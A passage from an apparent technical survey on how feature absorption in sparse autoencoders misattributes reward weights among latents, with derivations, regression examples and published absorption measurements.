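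Training the SAE to preserve the reward doesn't remove the problem. Beigi and colleagues add the term $\lambda\,(w_{\text{head}}\cdot h - w_{\text{head}}\cdot\hat h)^2$ to their SAE loss, where $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, so that the dictionary keeps the information that matters to the reward. This term is zero at every degree of absorption because it constrains only the total reward, not how that total is divided among the latents.

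Changing a latent and measuring the reward also reproduces the misleading weight. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how a latent varies with an output does not in general determine the effect of changing the latent. They recommend measuring the first-order effect of the change. For a step along a decoder direction, this is the inner product of that direction with the gradient of the output. The gradient of a linear reward head is $w_{\text{head}}$ everywhere, so the effect is exactly $\omega_i$. Pushing an activation along the "short" latent's direction therefore raises the reward by $b_C+\delta b_P$ per unit, and zeroing the latent on the word "short" removes the same amount. Both experiments correctly measure what the latent does, but they can't separate the two concepts because the decoder direction contains both.

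### A false preference, a hidden exception and an incomplete edit

Errors appear when someone reads the weights through the latents' labels. Suppose that $b_P=1$ and that absorption is complete:

| True reward for "short" itself, $b_C$ | Weight of the "short" latent | Total reward on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

The absorbing latent's weight equals the total reward on the child's cases, but someone reading the latent's label would likely take the weight to be the child's own share.

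With $b_C=0$, both latents have a weight of 1, and the system seems to value "short" in its own right. An investigator who takes both labels literally would add the weights and expect "short" to earn 2 and "stone" to earn 1, but they earn the same. The error might matter more with the pair "agrees with the user" and "agrees with the user's false claim", where a reward for agreement in general would look like a separate reward for endorsing falsehoods. Those two problems would need different fixes.

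When $b_C=-b_P$, words that start with S earn a reward and "short" is a real exception. The "short" latent has a weight of zero, so it drops out of any list of important concepts, and the investigator sees a reward for words that start with S with no sign of the exception. In the agreement example, training might have cancelled the reward for endorsing false claims, and the weights would not show it. Partial absorption hides the exception less completely, leaving a weight of $-(1-\delta)b_P$. With $\delta$ at about 0.78, the value that fits the toy model with varying magnitudes, this weight is $-0.22b_P$ instead of $-b_P$.

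Between these two cases, the weight on the child's latent can have the wrong sign. When $b_C$ is between $-\delta b_P$ and zero, the reward penalizes the child but the latent's weight is positive, as in the middle row of the table.

Absorption also makes it harder to remove an unwanted reward. Suppose an investigator decides that the reward for words that start with S is a mistake and sets the parent latent's weight to zero. The reward on "stone" falls from $b_P$ to 0. On "short", the child's latent still contributes $b_C+\delta b_P$, so a share $\delta$ of the unwanted reward remains. Beigi and colleagues build their "clean" reward this way, dropping the latents they flagged as signs of reward hacking. *SteerRM* (2026) similarly suppresses latents related to formatting when a reward model runs, to reduce the model's bias towards certain formats.

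Changing one latent's weight has no effect on inputs where the latent is inactive, which *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents as an advantage. But the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", so changing its weight has no effect there, even though the word starts with S. The edit is precise only if the latent fires wherever its concept occurs.

With further training, the model can learn to exploit the reward that survives the edit. Take $b_C=0$ and full absorption, and treat each word as a whole response. Before the edit, "short" and "stone" earned equal rewards. Afterwards, "short" earns $b_P$ and "stone" earns nothing. By the exponential formula for reward training, optimising the edited reward multiplies the odds of "short" against "stone" by $\exp(b_P/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. If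 $\beta$ is half of $b_P$, the factor is about 7.4. Another method of Beigi and colleagues subtracts the flagged part of the reward, multiplied by a penalty strength $\eta$. This would put "stone" at $-\eta b_P$ and leave "short" at $b_P$, widening the gap between absorbed cases and the rest.

An investigator who believes that the preference for "short" is spurious might make the opposite edit and delete the "short" latent. This lowers the reward on that word by $b_C + \delta b_P$, which also removes reward for its first letter. With $b_C=0$ and full absorption, there was no separate preference for "short" to remove, so the edit only makes the word an exception to the first-letter preference.

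### How much reward moves

The formula $\omega_C=b_C+\delta b_P$ gives the error on one input. The error over a dataset also depends on how often the child occurs. In the four-feature toy model, the rates were 0.25 for the parent and 0.05 for the child. The parent concept then earns an average of $0.25\,b_P$ per activation, of which $0.05\,\delta\, b_P$ passes through the child's latent. The share credited to the child is

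$$\delta\,\frac{p_C}{p_P} = \delta\cdot\frac{0.05}{0.25},$$

where $p_P$ and $p_C$ are the two rates. Full absorption moves one fifth of the parent's reward, and $\delta\approx0.78$ moves about 16 percent.

An error of a fifth is modest for the parent's total, but the misassigned reward can be the child's entire total: if $b_C=0$, all of the reward credited to "short" belongs to the first letter. The shares of several absorbed children add up. If latents for particular words fully absorbed 80 percent of the parent's occurrences, the parent's latent would still have the correct weight of $b_P$ but would contribute only a fifth of the parent's reward, and a summary by total contribution would show a long list of individual words. The rates of 0.25 and 0.05 were chosen for a toy model and do not indicate the share absorbed in a real model.

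### Fitted weights without a penalty

An investigator who can't inspect the reward head must rely on fitted weights, and might hope that the data would correct the error. For features that are simply present or absent, they do not. Under full absorption, the latents' activations are

$$z_P = P - C, \qquad z_C = C,$$

and substituting these into the true reward gives

$$b_P P + b_C C = b_P z_P + (b_P+b_C)\, z_C .$$

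The substitution also works in reverse, since $P=z_P+z_C$, so any reward written with the true features can be written with the absorbed latents, and vice versa. Both versions assign the same total reward to every response, so they give every observed choice the same probability and have the same likelihood. Fitting weights on the absorbed latents by maximum likelihood recovers $b_P$ and $b_P+b_C$, the same weights derived from the decoder. More data only makes the estimate of $b_P+b_C$ more precise.

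Statisticians call this choosing a coding for a categorical variable. The three categories here are words that don't start with S, words other than "short" that start with S, and the word "short". Two indicator variables and an intercept can represent these categories in several ways. Detmer and Slawski (2018) show in *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* that without a penalty, the fitted values are the same under every coding for any loss that is strictly convex in the linear prediction. The logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model meets this condition, so the result covers preference comparisons as well as numerical rewards.

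Both sets of weights are calculated correctly. The child's coefficient compares "short" with a word that doesn't start with S in the absorbed coding, and with other words that start with S in the clean coding. An investigator who asks what the system values about "short" in particular wants the second comparison, but the label on the absorbing latent doesn't indicate that its coefficient measures the first.

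Under partial absorption, the parent's latent still fires weakly on the child's cases. If the investigator uses the actual activations, the algebra is unchanged, with $z_P=P-\delta C$. Some analyses, however, record only whether a latent fires. They would count the parent's latent as active on the child's cases, so the recorded variables would be exactly $P$ and $C$, and the fitted weights would be correct even though the decoder-derived ones were not. This requires that the weak activation never reach zero, and in the toy model with varying magnitudes it sometimes did.

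### Penalties and the scale of activations

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, often more than there are preference comparisons, so an unpenalised fit has no unique solution. A common remedy is an L1 penalty on the weights, which sets many of them to zero. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior belief that most weights are near zero. The clean and absorbed codings have the same likelihood, but this prior means something different in each.

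Take $b_P=1$ and $b_C=0$, with the rates of 0.25 and 0.05 again. Suppose that an investigator observes the reward exactly, codes each latent as 0 or 1, uses no intercept, and minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\hat R)^2\big] + 0.05\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Under full absorption the two latents never fire together, so each weight has its own solution. For a latent that fires at rate $p$ on inputs with reward $r\ge 0$, the best weight is

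$$w = \frac{\max(p\,r - 0.05,\;0)}{p}.$$

This is a case of soft thresholding, which *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives as the general solution for orthogonal variables. The parent's latent fires at a rate of 0.20, so its weight is $(0.20-0.05)/0.20=0.75$. The child's latent fires at a rate of 0.05, so its weight is $(0.05-0.05)/0.05=0$.

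In the clean coding, the parent's latent fires at 0.25 and gets the weight 0.8. The child's weight is zero, because the remaining error on "short" is too small to justify the penalty on a second weight. The model therefore predicts a reward of 0.8 for every word that starts with S, including "short". With the absorbed coding, the model predicts 0.75 for most of these words and 0 for "short".

Here the error takes a different form. The fitted weights of 0.75 and 0 suggest a reward for the letter and no special reward for "short", which happens to be the correct reading. The prediction for "short" is wrong, however, because the parent's latent doesn't fire on it. Repeating the calculation for a real exception, with $b_C=-1$, shows how the penalty interacts with the coding:

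| True reward on "stone" and "short" | Coding | Parent's weight | Child's weight | Predicted for "stone" | Predicted for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Clean | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 1 | Absorbed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | Clean | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 0 | Absorbed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The absorbed coding gives identical weights whether or not the exception exists. The clean coding gives different weights, but misses the exception when there is one. Shrinking the child's weight to zero amounts to treating "short" like other words that start with S in the clean coding, and like words that don't in the absorbed coding. *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) describes the same effect in ordinary regression, where the penalty pulls each category towards the reference category the analyst chose.

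A weaker penalty reduces the problem without removing it. With a penalty of 0.02 instead of 0.05 and no exception, the absorbed weights are 0.9 and 0.6, while the clean coding predicts 0.92 for every word that starts with S. A squared penalty produces a similar gap. When the penalty is 0.05 times half the sum of squared weights, the prediction for "short" is 0.91 in the clean coding and 0.5 in the absorbed one.

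The results also depend on the units of the activations. An L1 penalty grows with the size of a weight, and a latent that fires more strongly needs a smaller weight to contribute the same reward. Scaling the absorbing latent's decoder column to length 1 changes only the units, but the latent then fires at 1.41 instead of 1. In the example with no exception, its fitted weight becomes 0.21 instead of 0, and the predicted reward on "short" is 0.29.

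Larsson and Wallin show that the choice of scaling matters on real data. On one of their datasets, the five variables with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of exactly zero when they instead divided each variable by its largest absolute value. They also prove that the penalty shrinks rare binary variables the most unless the analyst rescales them. Absorbing latents are rarer than the parent by construction, so they are especially prone to this shrinkage. Detmer and Slawski similarly observe that grouped penalties tend to penalise infrequent categories too heavily.

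For binary variables, Larsson and Wallin find that dividing each one by its variance removes the dependence on frequency but makes the estimates noisier. The example above has no intercept, so the corresponding step is to divide each latent by its firing rate. With a penalty of 0.05, the absorbed weights become 0.95 and 0.95, and the clean weights become 0.95 and 0. Both codings now predict 0.95 for "short", so the prediction is right again. But the absorbed weights misleadingly suggest a preference for "short" itself, as they did without a penalty.

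### Leaving latents out

Investigators also simplify a reward by choosing a subset of latents in advance. For example, *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from a limited number of latents selected as relevant to human preferences. If the selection includes the "starts with S" latent but omits the "short" latent, it appears to cover the whole concept but misses part of it.

With the same rates, $b_P=1$ and $b_C=0$, we fit the reward by ordinary least squares using only the parent's latent and an intercept. The latent is inactive in 80 percent of inputs, but the reward is still 1 on the 5 percent of inputs that contain "short". The intercept is therefore $0.05/0.80=0.0625$, and the weight on the latent is $1-0.0625=0.9375$. The model predicts 0.0625 both for "short", where the reward is 1, and for words with a reward of 0.

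The weight looks almost correct, but the model explains only 75 percent of the variation in reward, while the same single latent would explain all of it in a dictionary without absorption. Unlike with the complete dictionary, an investigator can therefore see the error caused by omitting a latent if they check the residuals as well as the weight. Most of the unexplained reward is on one word, which would suggest that something is missing. If there is a real exception, with $b_C=-1$, this sign disappears because the parent's latent predicts the reward perfectly, even though the model's only label, "starts with S", is wrong about "short".

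Guo and colleagues give a decomposition that accounts for the gap of 0.0625. They compare the change predicted by a regression on a summary of the activation with the true first-order effect of an edit, and divide the difference into three terms. A residual term measures curvature in the response and is zero here because the reward is linear. A covariance term measures whether the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity and is zero for an edit of fixed size. The third term, for omitted variables, is $0.9375-1=-0.0625$ for the parent's latent, which is the whole gap.

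The gap is small because the example has only two concepts. Across four combinations of language model and SAE, Guo and colleagues found that coefficients from single-latent regressions were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the first-order effects. When zeroing a single latent had an effect, the regressions predicted its sign correctly in 17 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 percent for gradients. The output they studied was the log-probability of an answer, not a reward, and absorption is only one possible cause of such gaps. The results still suggest caution about fitting rewards to a few latents at a time.

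Two IRL papers consider missing features more generally. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies a learner that assumes a linear reward but may observe only some of the relevant features, and warns of degraded performance and unexpected behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats an incomplete feature set as a separate version of the problem, in which the learner must find the missing features as well as the reward. Absorption makes it harder to notice that this version applies, because the missing part of the concept belongs to a latent with an unrelated label.

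### Where the equivalence fails

The clean and absorbed codings are equivalent only if the SAE reconstructs the activations and the child never appears without its parent. If either condition fails, absorption can change the total reward, and a careful enough check of the predictions might detect it.

The predicted reward can be wrong when feature magnitudes vary. Suppose the child is present at strength 1 and the parent at strength $s$. The parent's latent can add to the parent's direction but can't subtract from it, so if $s$ is below $\delta$, the predicted reward is too high by $(\delta-s)\,b_P$. With full absorption ($\delta=1$) and $s=0.6$, the excess is $0.4\,b_P$. At $\delta=0.78$ and $s=0.75$ it is only $0.03\,b_P$, so an SAE that has converged to partial absorption causes little error in the total.

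When a child appears without its parent, the decoder-derived reward is too high by $\delta b_P$. In a fit to behaviour, the child's coefficient averages over cases with and without the parent. If the parent is present in 95 percent of the child's cases and absorption is complete, an unpenalised least-squares fit gives the child's latent a weight of $b_C+0.95\,b_P$. This is too low by $0.05\,b_P$ when the parent is present and too high by $0.95\,b_P$ when it is absent. Inputs that contain the child without the parent are the most informative for detecting absorption. Spelling offers none, but looser hierarchies such as "dog" and "animal" may.

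Real SAEs also leave reconstruction error. If $e$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, the true reward is $\hat R + w_{\text{head}}\cdot e$, and the last term doesn't belong to any latent. A regression will attribute some of that term to any latent that tends to fire when the term is large. The BatchTopK toy model also suggests that an absorbed dictionary may reconstruct activations better than a clean one with the same L0, so an investigator who chose between dictionaries by how well they predict the reward could end up with the one that has more absorption.

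The formula for decoder-derived weights is exact only at the layer that feeds the reward head. Nadaf points out that the decomposition is linear while the computation that produces the final activation is not. For an SAE at an earlier layer, the inner product with $w_{\text{head}}$ leaves out how later layers change the latent's direction. The absorbing latent still contains the parent's direction at that earlier layer, but the reward it adds may depend on the rest of the input, and no single number $\delta b_P$ describes the error.

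Finally, someone may apply the inferred reward to text that differs from the text used to fit it. If "short" rises from a fifth of the parent's occurrences to half, the misattributed share of the parent's reward rises with it, although no weight has changed. A different failure occurs if the dictionary has an absorbing latent for "short" but the preference data never include that word. In the clean coding, the investigator learns $b_P$ from other words, and the parent's latent also fires on "short", so $b_P$ applies there too. In the absorbed coding, the parent's latent does not fire on "short", and the latent that fires instead never fires in the preference data, so a penalised fit gives that latent a weight of zero. The two models agree on every observed choice but differ by $b_P$ when "short" appears. Decoder-derived weights avoid this failure because they come from the reward head and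 the dictionary, and the absorbing latent's decoder direction includes the parent.

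## Measurements of absorption in language models

The share of a parent's reward that moves to a child, $\delta\,p_C/p_P$, depends on how fully a real SAE absorbs the parent and in what fraction of the parent's cases it does so. Measuring either quantity requires knowing when the parent is present. Most studies therefore use spelling, because whether a word starts with S is unambiguous.

### The first-letter test

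Chanin and colleagues designed their test around Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for it. Their prompts give a few words with their first letters and stop where the letter of one more word is due. That last word is always a single token, and the test uses the activation at its position. The procedure for each letter is:

1. Train a probe, a linear classifier, to tell from the activation whether the token starts with the letter. The probe's direction stands in for the letter's feature.
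2. Find the main latents with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the $k$ most useful latents. Begin with one latent and add another as long as it raises the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter falls when a given latent is set to zero. The preference is the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.
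5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

$$\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens of the letter that the probe recognises}} .$$

Step 2 avoids counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption. For example, when the feature for the letter L splits into capital and lower-case latents, adding the second latent raises the F1 score by about 0.08, so both become main latents.

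Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would work, as would any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine threshold is very low and mainly serves to discard unrelated latents before the slower ablation step, which provides the evidence that a latent has absorbed the letter feature.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

The clearest case comes from a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on the token "short", although the probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", activates instead.

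Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the model's preference for the letter S by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Latent 1085 does not look like a spelling latent, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, but its roughly fivefold activation makes up for the weak alignment.

That experiment does not show which part of latent 1085 matters, since its direction also carries whatever else the model represents about the word "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore projected the probe's direction out of the latent and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the letter's direction inside latent 1085 to name the letter. This latent is an example in a real SAE of the mixed decoder $f_C+\delta f_P$ from the toy models.

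In another experiment relevant to the edits discussed in the previous section, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different letter by zeroing the true letter's main latent and raising another letter's main latent to its usual level. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this changed the answer substantially on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. An edit to a parent's latent should fail on some tokens if other latents carry the parent there, although the experiment doesn't establish that the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

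### Width, sparsity and depth

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It showed no clear trend across layers and varied widely between letters.

The effect of L0 agrees with the theory, since a smaller budget of active latents makes saving one more valuable. The effect of width probably arises because a wider SAE has more latents for individual words, and each can absorb the first-letter feature.

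Raising L0 to reduce absorption can make latents less precise. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the main latents of low-L0 SAEs were precise but missed many tokens, while those of high-L0 SAEs missed fewer tokens but fired on many wrong ones. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best value differed between letters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports a similar pattern. As L0 rose, the probability that a parent's latent fired along with its child's went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, but by the last stage the latents had become polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. An investigator who raises L0 to avoid absorption may therefore credit the reward for "starts with S" to words that don't start with S.

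When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and interpretability scores generally improved for every type of SAE. Absorption also increased for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Choosing a dictionary by these usual scores could therefore yield more convincing labels but less reliable reward weights.

The ablation step also limits the test to earlier layers. At around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer, so the test would detect no absorption even if it were present. Chanin and colleagues report rates only up to layer 17 and believe that absorption continues in later layers. The missing layers matter for reward weights because the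 decoder-derived formula is exact only at the final layer.

The measured rate is probably an underestimate even in the earlier layers. A token counts only if none of the main latents activate and a single other latent dominates. The test therefore misses partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly represent the letter. Chanin and colleagues accepted these omissions because they wanted to establish beyond doubt that absorption occurs.

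### Counting partial and shared absorption

Karvonen and colleagues needed a measure for their benchmark that works at every layer, and they had found by manual inspection that the original measure missed many cases. In some SAEs, most absorption was partial, shared between latents, or both. Their new measure keeps the probe and the search for main latents but replaces the ablation with a check of which latents contribute the letter's direction to the reconstruction.

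Let $u$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A latent with activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ supplies $f_i\,d_i\cdot u$ units of the letter. If the main latents $M$ together supply less than the model's activation contains, the token gets the score

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A} f_i\, d_i\cdot u}{\sum_{i\in A} f_i\, d_i\cdot u+\sum_{i\in M} f_i\, d_i\cdot u},$$

where $A$ is the set of absorbing latents. Otherwise the score is zero. The benchmark averages the score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

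In the two-feature model from the proof, the average of this measure equals the share of the parent's reward that other latents carry. The child's latent supplies $\delta$ units of the parent's direction and the parent's latent supplies $1-\delta$, so the score is $\delta$ on a token with both features and zero on a token with only the parent. The average over tokens with the parent is $\delta\,p_C/p_P$. If a reward head assigned reward along the letter's direction, the benchmark's score would estimate how much of that reward an analysis credits to the wrong labels. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Chanin and colleagues draw this connection, since they were not studying rewards.

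The estimate is likely to be too high, though, because of how the benchmark chooses $A$. By default, it counts every latent outside $M$ with a positive projection on the probe as absorbing, however small the projection. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the letter's direction and the main latent supplies 9. Dozens of unrelated latents overlap slightly with that direction by chance, and their positive projections add 2 units while their negative projections subtract 1. The reconstruction is perfect and no latent has replaced the main one, yet the score is $2/11$, or 18 percent.

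The two ways of counting can give very different results for one SAE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports an average fractional score of 66.1 percent for an existing SAE for Mistral-7B, a larger open model. Full absorption, where every main latent falls below a threshold and another latent explains a substantial part of the letter, occurred on 17.0 percent of tokens. For GPT-2 Small, the best of three common types of SAE had a full-absorption rate of 21.4 percent. A reader could treat the full-absorption rates as cautious estimates and the fractional score as an upper estimate that includes accidental overlap.

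Both kinds of figure count each vocabulary token once, but reward accumulates over running text, where a few words make up much of the total. Frequent words are probably more likely to have their own latents that absorb the letter feature. If so, absorbing latents would carry a larger share of the reward in running text than in the vocabulary.

### From letters to concept families

First letters are an unusual kind of concept, so a high absorption rate for them may not generalize to concepts based on meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the fractional measure to ten families: weekdays, months, seasons, countries, US cities, languages, numbers, colours, directions and animals. They used natural occurrences of the members in a large text corpus, so common members counted more often than rare ones. The parent is a category such as "weekday", the main latents are those that best detect it, and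 a latent for "Monday" could be an absorbing latent.

Among the three common types of GPT-2 SAE, the lowest average absorption for these categories was 46.4 percent, so even in that type, latents other than the main ones carried nearly half of the category's direction. Dalili and Mahdavi's own architecture scored 23.9 percent, but they scored its latents in groups of six and the other SAEs' latents individually. If a system were rewarded for mentioning a weekday, an analysis using one of the common types might show much of that reward as separate preferences for particular days.

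But some of the 46.4 percent may not be absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that models represent concepts such as months in several dimensions, arranged in a ring. A single latent has one direction and can't cover a ring, so an SAE needs many latents for it even without an incentive to merge a parent with a child. In the Mistral SAE they selected 77 latents that responded to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 percent of the activation within that set. The fractional measure would count this spread as absorption if the search for main latents stopped early. Someone reading reward weights would still find the category's reward split among narrower labels, but these would be easier to recognise as related than "short" and "starts with S" are.

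### Absorbing latents that overlap the parent

In the account so far, the absorbing latent represents a child that lies wholly inside the parent. *A Geometric View* disputes this for most real cases. It treats each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and arranges these sets in a concept lattice, which orders them by inclusion. Roughly, latent A lies below latent B if B fires on at least 70 percent of A's tokens. The paper reports 7,067 absorbing latents in 36 of Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. None lay below its parent's latent, and for 99.99 percent neither latent lay below the other.

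That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because absorption stops the parent's latent from firing on the child's cases. Even a perfectly nested child would therefore share almost none of its firing tokens with the parent. Stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents do not start with the letter, whereas a latent for a true child would fire only on tokens that do.

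In one SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for "s" misses 682 test tokens that start with the letter. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. This latent responds to the letter sequence "st". It fires on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of the 4,379 tokens it fires on start with "s". When a token both starts with "s" and contains "st", the SAE uses the "st" latent.

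In the SAEs that select the largest activations, the parent's latent also fails to fire for a different reason than in the proof. In the proof, the parent's encoder subtracts the child, so the latent's input drops towards zero. In these SAEs, the parent's latent usually still responds to the letter, but other latents have larger activations. With 20 latents allowed per token, the parent latent's input was positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only the child's latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. With 80 or more allowed, the parent latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, far too low to be selected.

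The error in the reward weights is easier to detect when the absorbing latent also fires outside the parent, because the predicted reward is then wrong too. Suppose that latent 2108 fully absorbs a reward $b_P$ for starting with "s", that the main latent never fires when latent 2108 does, and that "st" earns nothing itself. An unpenalised least-squares fit would then give latent 2108 a weight of $0.56\,b_P$, the average reward over the tokens it fires on. The predicted reward would be too low by $0.44\,b_P$ on "stasis" and too high by $0.56\,b_P$ on "RestController", so held-out examples of both kinds would expose the error.

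Most absorbing latents are much narrower than latent 2108. They typically respond to a word or stem, often along with its translations. For example, one latent fires on "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Each accounts for about 1 percent of the tokens that the parent's latent misses. In an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to cover half of its absorbed tokens.

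A reward for the letter would therefore be spread across the weights of dozens of latents. Each absorbing latent's weight could be wrong by as much as $b_P$, so a list sorted by weight might contain a long run of latents for unrelated words. In a list sorted by total contribution, the same latents would rank so low that an investigator might never look at them, although together they could account for a substantial part of the reward. A fit with an L1 penalty would tend to set their weights to zero because each fires so rarely.

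*A Geometric View* also shows that latents often miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. Absorbing latents accounted for only 19 percent of the misses across all the SAEs, but for 50 to 71 percent in those that select the largest activations and have 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of up to 80. Some ReLU SAEs with a low L0 had no latent for the letter, and on many of their missed tokens no other latent for the letter fired either. In other cases the model itself represented the letter weakly. Other latents had absorbed 6 of the 243 Indonesian verbs starting with "m" that the probe classified correctly and the main latent missed.

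These misses have different consequences for the reward. If the model barely represents the letter on an Indonesian verb, a reward head that uses that direction would give the verb little reward, so an inactive latent is close to correct. If the letter's direction is present but no latent carries it, the reward falls in the SAE's reconstruction error and remains unexplained. Only absorption attributes the reward to another concept. In the "s" example, the main latent detects 77 percent of the letter's tokens, other latents absorb about 16 percent, and the remaining 7 percent are misses of the other kinds. Counting every miss as misattributed reward would therefore overstate the problem by nearly half.

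### Latents lost when an adjective is added

Absorption predicts that making a description more specific can silence the latents for the general concept. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested something close to this without looking for absorption in particular. They put nouns into the sentence "This is a ...", added up to five adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents for "shovel" to remain active and those for "yellow" to join them. With $S_0$ for the latents active on the bare noun and $S_k$ for those active after $k$ adjectives, the fraction lost is

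$$\frac{|S_0\setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

Over 200 such sequences, the loss was typically between 20 and 60 percent. It grew with each adjective and was often greater in deeper layers. The main results are for the smallest Gemma 3 model, and models of up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern.

Bolik and colleagues judge absorption to be an incomplete explanation for the loss of latents. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should lose noticeably fewer latents, since they are designed to reduce it, but the trends were similar for all types of SAE. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and Matryoshka SAEs can still absorb a great deal. They were among the three types in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison, where no type had an absorption score below 46.4 percent on concept families. The similar losses across types therefore limit how much absorption could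 explain, but they do not show that its share is small.

Bolik and colleagues checked whether the adjective had pushed the encoder inputs of the lost latents far below zero or only to around zero. Of the lost latents that had been active earlier in the network, around 80 percent had an input near zero on the noun. The researchers interpreted this as removal of an active latent without strong suppression. Full absorption would produce the same result, since it also brings the input of the parent's latent to zero.

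Other findings suggest causes besides absorption. In the middle layers, roughly 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may have already used the information and stopped representing it. An SAE applied to a single layer would not detect this.

A loss on this scale affects reward weights, whatever its cause. If a system is rewarded for mentioning shovels, the latents that carry the reward on "shovel" may partly differ from those that carry it on "old yellow shovel". Weights fitted on plain descriptions could then give poor predictions on detailed ones, and looking for one absorbing latent per word would not fully explain why.

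### A faulty latent or an ill-fitting label

Calling a silent latent an error assumes that it should have represented the human concept. *A Geometric View* questions this assumption. For each of the 36 SAEs and each letter, the paper examines the smallest latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5 percent of the 936 cases. In 55 percent, it covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place, and the paper describes the learned concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Even that description fits loosely, since none of the simple descriptions tested reached an F1 score above 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. On this view, the absorption rate partly measures how far an SAE's concepts are from a label that people chose.

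The projection experiment on latent 1085 limits how far that view holds. The first-letter direction inside the "short" latent changed the model's answer, and the probe had found that direction from S words in general. The model therefore used the same information for "short" as for other S words, and the SAE split that information between latents with unrelated labels. Absorption here involves the model's computation as well as human categories. However, the prompts asked for first letters, and the direction may matter much less in ordinary text.

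A reward head makes the question more definite because it determines which direction matters. Suppose it rewards the direction that latents 6510 and 1085 share. Then it is a mistake to read their weights as two separate preferences, whatever people call that direction. If the direction represents "s near the start", the label "starts with S" is also wrong. Moving reward from one latent to the other would correct the mistake about preferences, but correcting the label requires a better description of the concept.

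Both problems would matter more for concepts related to a system's goals. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where people need to rely on a latent to fire every time, but they measured absorption only for letters. Karvonen and colleagues also used letters, Dalili and Mahdavi added everyday categories, and none of them tested deception or sycophancy. We can't assume that the rates they found apply to these concepts. People may disagree about whether a reply is sycophantic, which isn't a problem with a token's first letter, and a probe trained on their labels would reflect that disagreement. The original test also needs a task that the model answers with a single token, which is hard to devise for deception. Karvonen and colleagues' measure needs only labelled examples and a probe, so researchers could apply it to a pair such as "agrees with the user" and "agrees with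 the user's false claim".

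## Studies that attribute reward to latents

Several research groups have attributed reward to SAE latents, and absorption could affect each pipeline at a different point. None of them measured absorption, and no published experiment appears to have varied absorption in a dictionary and then measured the recovered reward weights. The claims below about absorption in these studies are therefore inferences from applying the derivation above to the set-ups the researchers describe.

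### Recovering a reward from two policies

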